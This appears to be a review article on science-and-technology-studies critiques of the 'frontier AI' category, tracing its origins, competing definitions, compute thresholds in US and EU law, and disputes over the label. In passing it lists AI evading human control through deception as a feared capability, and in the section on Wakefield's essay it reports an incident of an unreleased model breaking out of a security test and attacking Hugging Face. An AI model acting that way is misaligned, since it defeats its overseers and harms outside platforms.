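# Critiques of "Frontier AI" and Capability-Centred Risk Assessment from Science and Technology Studies

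## What do scholars of science and technology ask about a category?

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, including the newest models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, governments and the companies that build these models have used the term to single them out for special oversight. They have judged the risk mainly by testing what a model can do, such as whether it can give substantial help with a cyberattack. Many criticisms of the term and the method come from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how people make scientific knowledge, technologies and the categories that go with them, and what social effects follow.

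Four terms recur in the dispute. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and that they or others can then adapt to many tasks. General-purpose AI largely overlaps with this term but is defined by use, as AI that can competently do a wide range of different tasks. The European Union's AI Act makes it a legal category. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs of recent years have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Frontier AI is the highest tier of AI, though definitions differ on whether danger, relative capability or training compute determines what belongs in it.

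Writers often use terms for advanced AI as if they were interchangeable. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 such terms. The choice of term and definition has legal effects. A statutory definition determines what a law covers and what a regulator may enforce, and courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the specialists' meaning. The choice can also tilt a debate before any law exists. The review reports a finding by Krafft and colleagues that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical function while policymakers favour definitions based on human-like performance, a preference that may turn policy towards future threats. An STS scholar studying a term like "frontier AI" first asks who drew the line, what they wanted it for, and what happens to the things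 and people on either side of it, and leaves for later the question of whether the definition is correct.

### Four ideas about categories and expertise

These questions have a history outside computing. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how classification systems work in practice and affect the people they classify. Their examples range from a seventeenth-century mortality table, which listed "fainted in a bath" and "itch" as causes of death, to apartheid South Africa. Under the Population Registration Act of 1950, officials there assigned every person to a racial group, which determined where that person could live and work. The sorting did not rest on a scientific definition of race. Officials started from the boxes on the 1951 census returns, and the board that heard disputed cases ruled out descent as a test and judged people by appearance and "general acceptance".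 Board officials examined hair, profiles and ear lobes, and in the "pencil test" police stuck a pencil into someone's hair to see if it stayed. Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, had crossed the race lines five times by the age of fifty. About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded.

Bowker and Star chose such an extreme case partly because it makes subtler ones easier to see, and the same mechanism carries over to a class of software. People with a political aim present a classification as a technical matter. Others build forms, databases and laws on top of it, and eventually nobody notices that there was a choice. Bowker and Star call this naturalisation. They also describe how officials mixed two ways of defining a group. Under a strict rule, a thing belongs if it meets stated conditions, while under the other method it belongs if it resembles a typical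 member. South African law was presented as having the precision of a strict rule, but officials on the street and in hearings judged by resemblance, and the mixture left those in power with great discretion. Definitions of frontier AI use both methods, since a threshold for training operations is a strict rule and "highly capable" calls for judgement.

None of this is a case against classifying. Bowker and Star say that every category favours one point of view and silences another, in a passage from *Sorting Things Out* excerpted by the information architect Peter Morville. They call this unavoidable and "not an inherently bad thing", but still an ethical choice.

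People compete for the authority to decide what belongs in a category. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term boundary work for the way scientists describe science selectively to distinguish themselves from others and gain authority, money or independence. One of his cases is Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century, where phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull, had a popular reputation as legitimate scientists. The city's anatomists tried to exclude them from science, accusing them of having religious ambitions, holding theories too vague to test, and courting popular opinion over expert opinion. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged George Combe, a leading phrenologist, to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on the doctrine. Combe answered that the experts had already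 declared their contempt and could not judge him fairly, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. The anatomists won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

The third idea concerns the people such a line leaves out. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne described what happened to sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain in May 1986 brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident. Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the affected areas, with assurances that the ban would last three weeks, but then extended it indefinitely. Across the country the contamination affected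 some 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

The three-week forecast came from a model of how caesium behaves in alkaline clay, which binds it chemically. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and passes into the vegetation and then back into the lambs. The scientists discovered their mistake only over the next two years, when the readings did not fall. Meanwhile, they tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on fenced plots of fell and testing the sheep inside. Farmers pointed out that hill sheep are used to roaming open ground and would lose condition in an enclosure, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. They also advised farmers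 to hold lambs on the cleaner valley grass, which every hill farmer knew was scarce.

Wynne argues that the official advice could not work without the farmers' knowledge of sheep, grass and their own hills, although they had no special knowledge of radiochemistry. This is a narrower claim than that the public knows best. STS scholars disagree about how far it extends. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans, revisits the Cumbrian case with a theory that separates expertise from political rights and calls for more public involvement in some technical decisions and less in others. On this theory, the farmers' case supports consulting uncertified specialists rather than citizens in general.

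Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, examined the methods experts use. Governments rely on risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and similar predictive tools, which she calls technologies of hubris because their rigour gives a false impression that they have covered every risk. Toxicologists, for example, have become very good at measuring the harm from one substance at a time, but people are exposed to many substances together and over long periods. Testing each chemical more accurately does not close that gap, which comes from the framing, the prior decision about what question to ask. She found the same pattern after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, where a chemical plant of American design killed thousands. The industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a company moves a technology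 between very different industrial cultures.

Jasanoff proposes asking four further questions about any such project: what it is for, who could be hurt, who benefits, and how anyone would know. She wants these questions to complement prediction rather than replace it. She also does not think public participation and transparency are enough. Participation may come too late to affect the decision, and research has found that transparency can inflame a controversy as easily as calm it.

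### Technology in its setting

The caesium model that Wynne studied failed because of where scientists used it, and this dependence on context is central to the sociotechnical view. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules and organisations that make it work. On this view, properties such as safety or fairness belong to the whole system, so nobody can determine them from the technology alone.

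The best-known statement of the view for AI is a 2019 paper on fairness in machine learning by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three co-authors. Computer scientists work by abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and his co-authors described five "abstraction traps" that this habit can lead to.

- In the framing trap, designers model too little of the system in which fairness has to hold. They measure, say, how well a score predicts reoffending and leave out the judge who reads the score and may or may not follow it.
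- The portability trap is to carry a tool from the social setting for which its makers designed it into another where it misleads or does harm.
- In the formalism trap, designers take a mathematical definition for the whole of an idea, such as fairness, whose meaning people contest and settle case by case.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people and institutions change their behaviour once the tool arrives.
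- In the solutionism trap, designers never consider that the best answer might involve no new technology.

The clay-soil model fits the portability trap closely, although it involved no software. A defender of abstraction can fairly reply that every model leaves something out, and that engineers could build nothing otherwise. The traps are errors about which omissions matter, so a critic who alleges one has to identify the omission and show that it changes the answer.

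In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to three research communities: AI safety, which they associated with the risk of human extinction; fair machine learning, which is concerned with inequity; and work on robots and other autonomous systems, which is concerned with accidents. They credited AI safety with looking at technology on a longer and wider timescale than most engineers do, but thought its social inquiry was limited to catastrophes. They also suggested that a field can become skilled at avoiding the traps in its formal work and still put off the social risks that made those traps dangerous. A companion paper, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), proposed four things to ask of any such field: what it counts as valuable, how well its formal problem matches the real domain, who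 takes part in reaching agreement, and what happens when the problem specification proves inadequate. These questions restate Jasanoff's concerns in engineering terms, and capability tests leave the question of who takes part most open.

### Where a category comes from and whether it holds

Showing that interested people made a category does not show that the category is false. Philosophers call that inference the genetic fallacy, and careful STS scholars avoid it. Gieryn discusses John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall called science empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but theoretical and a form of high culture when he contrasted it with engineering. These descriptions served his campaign, yet Gieryn warns against explaining them as mere fictions, because science really does have both sets of qualities. Similarly, phrenology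 was wrong even though the Edinburgh anatomists had careers and reputations to protect.

A category can also fail even when no one's self-interest is to blame. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary progress in chips overtook the threshold, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade while the controls became less and less effective. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives this as an example of governance misspecification, in which lawmakers regulate a proxy for what they care about and the proxy gradually stops matching it.

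The origin of a category does give a reason to check it. It suggests which alternatives its makers passed over and who is harmed if the line is in the wrong place. That reason is stronger when only the people who drew the line can test it. Cumbria again shows both the value and the limits of such a reason. Many farmers privately suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where the authorities had covered up much about a reactor fire in 1957. Scientists insisted that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. They later conceded that only about half the caesium came from there, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers' well-founded distrust was a good reason to look again, but it could not tell them how much of the caesium came from each source.

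STS scholars who criticise the category "frontier AI" therefore argue that people with identifiable interests drew its boundary, that they could have drawn it elsewhere, and that their choice has effects. Whether the boundary picks out the models that most need oversight is a separate question, which requires evidence about the models and how people use them.

### The critics and their objections

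Only some of the critics work in STS. Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technologies, and Brigitte Nerlich, who studies language and metaphor in public debates about science, do. Gina Helfrich writes as an AI ethicist, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists. Roel Dobbe comes from system safety, the engineering tradition that traces accidents to failures of control across a whole system rather than to one faulty part. The critics often reach similar conclusions for different reasons, so a rebuttal of the historical argument about the word "frontier" may not answer the engineering argument about accidents.

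The dispute also does not split neatly between technical researchers and everyone else. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies with human participants less than their colleagues did, and to collaborate less across disciplines. Yet many technically minded participants complained about reducing complicated harms to a single number. The team recruited mainly through one conference that brings the two communities together, so the sample probably understates how far apart they are elsewhere.

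Frontier-risk researchers study severe risks from the most capable models and defend treating those models as a separate regulatory class. The critics raise three objections. First, they argue that the companies that build the models created the category "frontier AI", and that the label serves those companies' interests and misdirects public attention. Second, they argue that assessors who start from what a model can do put its capabilities ahead of its deployment context, meaning the people, institutions, tools and defences around a model in use. Third, they argue that developers, who write many of the tests and set the thresholds, have too much say over what counts as a risk.

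## Who made the category "frontier AI", and how did it enter law?

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the category it now names. In *Frontier AI*, written in October 2023 shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Nerlich (2023) looked for the phrase's origins in the Oxford English Dictionary, the news database Nexis and the academic database Scopus. The dictionary's earliest example of "frontier technology" comes from a 1955 issue of an American ordnance magazine and concerns guided missiles. Its other example is a 2018 tweet that lists AI with blockchain and biometrics among technologies that could help with development and health problems. In both examples, "frontier" is praise for something new.

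The phrase "frontier AI" appears in her news search from around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March of that year *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, the science minister, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues" and to study the legal and ethical problems that might follow. In April *CIO Magazine* described China as the leader in frontier AI research such as deep learning. Scopus held only nine articles with the phrase, the earliest published in 2019 by Chinese authors writing about medicine. Another Chinese paper from 2019, on finance, counted expert systems among the "frontier artificial intelligence technologies", although such systems were decades old.

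In these examples, "frontier" describes a field of research or technology in general. Nobody used it to single out a few models or as a warning. The evidence is thin, since English searches miss Chinese terms for the same thing, and Nerlich noted that the Chinese uses needed more research. Her account also skips the years between 2019 and 2023, when large language models became central to the field and the phrase could have acquired its new sense.

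### A definition by possible danger

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published on 6 July, gave the phrase "frontier AI" a regulatory meaning. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gave four examples: letting a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

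The definition says "could" because the group wanted rules to apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do, so it covers suspected capabilities as well as proven ones. They thought no general-purpose model at the time had reached the level they meant. The category therefore began as a description of models that companies had not built, and the group advised regulators to assume that the next generation might belong to it. They left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers had once asked a drug-discovery system for toxic molecules and received more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The group thought more targeted rules suited such tools better, since the law can more easily hold someone liable for building a dangerous tool on purpose.

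Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier AI separately. The first was that capabilities can appear without warning. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, had improved suddenly in several models. Users also kept finding new abilities after release. Sceptics had argued that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and shrink under a smoother measure. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, since the answer to a sum is either right or wrong, and that nobody knows beforehand which smooth measure will predict those results.

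Safeguards also fail, because users look for ways around them and developers cannot guard against abilities they have not discovered. Capabilities spread too. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make it work), and within a week people had posted them on public websites. The group concluded that rules for particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would miss part of the danger because they cannot reach criminals and hostile governments. It proposed safety standards, registration, reporting and perhaps licences, and argued that self-regulation by companies would not be enough.

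They called their definition too imprecise for use in regulation. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as whatever aims at new and broad capabilities, dangerous or not. Over the next three years, governments and companies chose between defining the frontier by danger and defining it by relative capability.

### Companies and governments take up the term

On 26 July 2023, less than three weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for AI safety. Their launch announcement defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, a definition that, taken literally, excludes every existing model.

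In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, explaining that the new name reflected its focus. Nerlich traced the government's definition of "frontier AI" to a blog post that three of the July paper's authors had written for their institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Both texts describe capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". The government had made the definition the official description of the taskforce's subject within about two months, although the definition's authors had thought it unready for regulation.

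The government changed the definition for the summit itself. Its papers for Bletchley and the declaration countries signed there on 1 November describe frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted almost the same wording in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Danger remained the reason for holding the summits, but a model no longer had to be potentially dangerous to count as frontier AI.

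### Did industry coin it?

On 16 October 2023 the British science department announced on Twitter that the summit would seek a global consensus on the risks of frontier AI. Jack Stilgoe replied that the government had let industry set the agenda, and that the term "was coined by Open AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, asked him for a source. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", and that he understood people had used the term earlier. This exchange prompted Nerlich's search. In their disagreement, the two men conflated coining a term, defining it and promoting it, which different people can do.

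Newspapers and magazines had printed the phrase five years earlier, so OpenAI did not coin it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper whose lead author, Toby Shevlane, worked at Google DeepMind, defined it for models before the July paper did. Anderljung and colleagues quote that definition in a footnote. It describes a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average capability of the most capable existing models and also differs from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. Who first used the phrase for a class of models remains unknown.

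The author list gives Stilgoe more support on who defined the category. Of the 24 authors, eight gave an affiliation with a company that builds AI models: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research arm. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, did the work while he was a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Ó hÉigeartaigh was right by headcount, because 19 of the 24 had no stated tie to OpenAI. But the title-page notes credit three people with a significant contribution that included writing, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. The third was Markus Anderljung of GovAI. OpenAI also put the paper on its website at the same time.

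The paper's funding is harder to trace than its authors' employment. The acknowledgements thank 35 people for their comments and name no funder. The group also stated that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim, so readers can't treat the paper simply as OpenAI's position. The authors expected that governments would need expertise from the companies at the frontier, and warned that rules written with such help might lean towards industry, a concern that also applies to the paper itself. They advised taking detailed input from academics and civil society before anyone acted on the proposals.

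Stilgoe's claim is best supported as a claim about who promoted the term. Four of the leading developers named their joint body after the category within weeks, but a government department did as much as any company when it applied the term to a taskforce and an international summit. It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI staff and a policy institute together wrote the definition that spread, and that companies and the British government then popularised the term. Whether the term misleads the public is a separate question.

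### Measuring a model against its rivals

The Frontier Model Forum has since replaced its launch definition. For membership purposes, it now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on either conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum, which is funded by member fees, chose a wider definition than "current state of the art" so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

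*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses a very similar test. It counts as frontier AI any general-purpose model or system that is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. It defines the class by capability because capability is more directly related to risk than computing power or spending is. Four of its authors (Anderljung, Miles Brundage, O'Keefe and Robert Trager) had also signed the July 2023 paper. By 2026 Brundage and O'Keefe had left OpenAI, and none of the authors gave an affiliation with a leading developer. An industry body and a group of outside researchers had reached nearly the same definition, so a critic cannot dismiss it merely by pointing to who wrote it. But the overlap in names shows how small the circle of people writing these definitions has been.

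Definitions that compare a model with its rivals differ in how long they cover it. A model leaves the British government's class on the day someone releases a better one, but it leaves the Forum's class only when a model at least as good has been widely available for a year. Brundage and colleagues point out that any test based on time would cover very few systems if progress on general benchmarks slowed, because last year's best score would be just below this year's. Their test also misses specialised models that do poorly on general benchmarks but are dangerous in one field.

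The most recent definition is meant to cover those. It appears in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report dated November 2026 from the World Internet Conference, an organisation that grew out of China's annual internet summit. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report, three years after Ó hÉigeartaigh's exchange with Stilgoe, and the contributors included staff of Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. The report defines frontier AI by capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains" and includes robots and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention). It rejects any fixed threshold for training compute and holds that the boundary of the frontier moves with deployment conditions, including a system's tools, permissions and operating environment.

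On this view, the same model could fall inside or outside the category depending on what its operator lets it do. Anderljung and colleagues had similarly allowed that a model might stop qualifying as society's defences improved. But tools and permissions are still technical conditions. The definition does not mention the users or the institutions that have to cope with the results, which are the parts of the setting that STS scholars care about most.

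### How a computing threshold became law

American law adopted the category before it used the word "frontier". Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and a later administration rescinded, covered "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the order's two definitions. One covers models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The July paper lists the same three dangers plus disinformation, and its wording of the quoted phrase differs by one word.

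The order's other definition applied temporarily to reporting duties, until the Commerce Department wrote its own. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. The July paper had also used 10²⁶ FLOP as its example threshold, because that was perhaps more than anyone had yet used. Neither resemblance proves that officials copied the paper, since the order and the paper could both reflect ideas then in general circulation.

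California wrote the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold into law at its second attempt. The first bill, SB 1047, reached the state senate's final vote in May 2024 with two alternative tests. A model qualified if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or with enough computing power that its developer could expect it to perform as well as a model trained on that scale in 2024. The second test would have kept the law useful as training became more efficient. After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and a model then had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway and convened a working group, whose report became the basis of SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased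 developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), legally defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Danger defined the category in 2023, but SB 53 defines it by training compute, whether or not the model is dangerous, and danger becomes relevant only at a later stage.

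Other legislatures followed California. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's RAISE Act began with a threshold similar to California's, along with a $100 million floor on computing costs and a rule covering distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones). Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost floor and the distillation rule with California's language. Illinois SB 315 and a bipartisan draft of a federal law also match that language.

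The European Union's AI Act calls its regulated class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" rather than "frontier" models. The class covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 51 presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can rebut the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and its criteria include the number of users, so the setting of use has a small place in the European definition.

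Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for these definitions. No model on the market had passed 10²⁶ FLOP when the executive order adopted the number. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the threshold uses computing power as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Both proxies can become less reliable. Better algorithms produce more capable models from less computing power, and some recent models owe much of their ability to the computing power they use when answering, which no training threshold counts. The number began as a placeholder and is now shared by three states' laws, which is close to what Bowker and Star meant by naturalisation.

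### One model under eight tests

Suppose that late in 2026 a firm with annual revenue of $300 million releases a general-purpose model it trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On general benchmarks, it beats every model that has been on the market for more than a year but loses to the best current ones.

| Test | Is it frontier AI? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Possible danger (July 2023) | Unclear | Whether it could have a dangerous capability |
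| Parity with the most advanced models (UK government, Seoul) | No | Better models exist |
| 12-month comparison (the industry Forum) | Yes | It beats all widely deployed older models |
| At most one year behind (January 2026) | Yes | It is better than last year's best |
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless the firm rebuts the presumption | It exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | It falls short of 10²⁶ FLOP |
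| First version of California's SB 1047 (never law) | Probably | Its likely performance matches a large model of 2024 |
| Capability and deployment conditions (November 2026) | Depends | Its special strengths, tools and permissions |

No one can apply the danger test without examining the model. If any older model already had one of the capabilities on the 2023 list, this better one might well have it too. Yet Anderljung and colleagues also suggested exempting all models below 10²⁶ FLOP, which would exempt the firm without any examination. Their main definition could therefore cover a model that their practical shortcut exempts.

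In the American states the firm's revenue does not matter at first, because the model is below the computing threshold. It would start to matter if the firm did more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further reinforcement learning, which under SB 53 would cross that threshold and make the firm a frontier developer. The firm would then have to publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. With revenue below $500 million, it would still not have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. If a much larger company bought control of it, the buyer's revenue would also count, and the firm could face the full set of duties even though the model had not changed.

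Revenue plays no part in the EU's computing test. The firm's best argument for rebutting the presumption is that its model performs worse than the current leaders, and the Commission judges how far behind a model must be for that argument to succeed. The two year-based tests cover the model regardless of how it compares with the leaders, but neither has legal force. One governs membership of an industry body, and the other is part of a proposal for audits.

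The comparison with older models also depends on what counts as "widely deployed". Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their latest models to selected organisations because the models are skilled at cyberattack and defence. Under the Forum's wording, a model restricted in this way does not raise the standard that other models must beat, however capable it is.

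### Why regulate a few firms?

Defenders of the category know that lines like these are crude, but they draw them so that governments can supervise a few well-resourced companies and leave everyone else alone. Anderljung and colleagues wanted small and academic developers, whose models probably add little to the overall risk, to be sure that they were exempt. California's legislators likewise cited "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" in the findings of SB 53. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost around $100 million or more in 2023, so anyone above the line could afford to comply. A developer can also work out before training starts whether it will cross a computing threshold, whereas it cannot know whether a rival will release a better model next month.

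Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that officials can follow frontier AI development without a large new bureaucracy because only a small number of firms build these systems. He adds that new capabilities are most likely to appear there first, when society is least prepared for them. He estimates that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within 12 months, so watching the frontier shows a government what many more people will soon be able to do.

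The same speed is a reason not to exempt developers behind the frontier. If a dangerous capability reaches smaller developers a year or so after the leaders, they will have it while exempt from the law. The California legislature conceded in another finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. The act requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes.

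Ball has a different worry about fixed thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, they will cover smaller firms that cannot afford to comply, and they have already missed some reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate companies instead of models, so that the rules cover everything a leading firm builds, including what it uses only internally. California's revenue test goes part of the way by reserving the heaviest duties for large companies, but those duties apply only if the company has also trained a model above the threshold. A rule based wholly on firms would solve the threshold problem but leave another gap, because the firm with $300 million in revenue would probably fall outside it even if its model proved to be dangerous.

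## Does the label "frontier AI" mislead?

Critics have argued that the label "frontier AI" misleads by association and by emphasis. Some say it suggests a story that does not fit the technology. Their argument rests on history and metaphor, and they disagree about what the word "frontier" suggests. Critics also say the label leads people who use it to focus on some problems and overlook others. This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

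### Open land or a fence

Nerlich observed that "frontier" suggests both promise and danger. The early dictionary examples she gives for "frontier technology" are entirely positive, while Anderljung and colleagues defined "frontier AI" in 2023 solely in terms of danger. A company can therefore use the term both to attract investors and to ask for regulation.

In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that the idea of a frontier gives people a "permission structure", an excuse for doing what they would otherwise hesitate to do. They compare it to the American West. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner explained the country's character and politics by its westward expansion. From the 1980s Patricia Nelson Limerick and other historians replied that white settlers wanted the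 land and used the idea of the frontier to justify subjugating other people.

Sanders and Schneier find the same pattern in AI. AI companies train models on copyrighted work before any court has settled whether they may, much as gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land, staked private claims and took the water rights. OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to sort training data that included graphic descriptions of violence and abuse. AI companies also hope to use the legal shield that has protected social media firms from liability for what their users post. The frontier once fed a belief in American exceptionalism, which could now justify an arms race with China.

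These parallels show companies behaving like prospectors, but the essay gives no case in which a company used the frontier to excuse its conduct. Uber and Airbnb, two of its examples of firms that ignored local rules, did not need such a label. The essay also says that people called the foundation models behind chatbots "frontier AI" as early as 2018, but the uses Nerlich found from that year refer to AI research in general. The essay's remedies include decent terms for data workers, publicly owned AI models, and a cap on corporate profits. None involves a change of vocabulary, which suggests that Sanders and Schneier regard the metaphor as more a symptom than a cause.

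The geographer Stephanie Wakefield makes the opposite complaint. In her essay *Frontier Panic* (July 2026), she argues that "frontier model" began as a technical comparison and that safety campaigners and companies then turned it into the name of a dangerous object. She draws a parallel with climate politics, citing a 2010 talk in which the earth scientist Johan Rockström likened humanity to a man at the edge of Victoria Falls and pointed to a fence upstream that marked the safe distance. Wakefield thinks AI companies have set up a similar boundary. In her account, they warn of a catastrophe beyond some threshold, present themselves as the only people able to measure how near it is, and so claim the authority to say how others should develop the technology.

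She also draws on Turner, but for her the frontier changed the people who entered it. The federal government helped with land grants, canals and railways and otherwise left settlers fairly free. She wants the same for AI, with public support for people who train, modify and break openly available models at home. She fears that a few companies will turn a living technical field into a service they administer, though she says control as such is not the danger.

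Two facts weaken Wakefield's case. She likens the companies' warnings to forecasts of climate disasters that had not occurred, but her essay opens with an incident that had occurred, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Current law also does little to keep newcomers out. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish and report, but it requires no licence, and someone experimenting in a garage is nowhere near its computing threshold. Her case is stronger for the restrictions that companies impose themselves, such as Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model, because outsiders have little say in those.

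Two essays that start from the same historian reach opposite conclusions, one that the word encourages too much permissiveness and the other that it encourages too much restriction. Both conclusions could be true of some listeners, but neither essay offers evidence about how listeners in general understand the word. The experience of the past three years suggests that the metaphor has little influence of its own. Campaigners and legislators attached duties to the word "frontier", yet anyone could still use it to promise a new land of opportunity.

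### Helfrich's case against the term

*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024), published in *AI and Ethics*, argues that readers should reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, summarises her reasoning in a few lines, which can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

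- "Frontier AI" is hype, and what it describes is hypothetical.
- The harms that AI already causes are real.
- Talk of frontier AI moves collective attention towards "existential risk", meaning threats to the survival of humanity, and away from those real harms.
- People should therefore stop using the term.

The premise that frontier AI is hypothetical was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that no existing general-purpose model fitted their definition. The attack on Hugging Face was real, although it fell far short of a threat to human survival. The charge of hype also covers two different claims, because a company can exaggerate what its models do, the danger they pose, or both. The white paper that reports Helfrich's argument also describes OpenAI's claim to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the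 mathematics of fluids. The company reportedly used about 10,000 cooperating agents for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal checking. Ravindran and colleagues complain about the cost of this result but do not call it imaginary.

Calling a harm "hypothetical" is also a weak objection, because every harm that a precaution is meant to prevent is hypothetical until it happens, and governments build flood defences on that basis. A better objection would be that the harm is improbable, or that nobody can say anything useful about it in advance, and each of these needs its own argument. The philosopher Seth Lazar takes up the second in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He accepts that speculation can become baseless, and he would limit ethical forecasting to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and the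 societies that will use it. That limit would rule out much of what people say about existential risk but allow planning for cyberattacks by a slightly better model.

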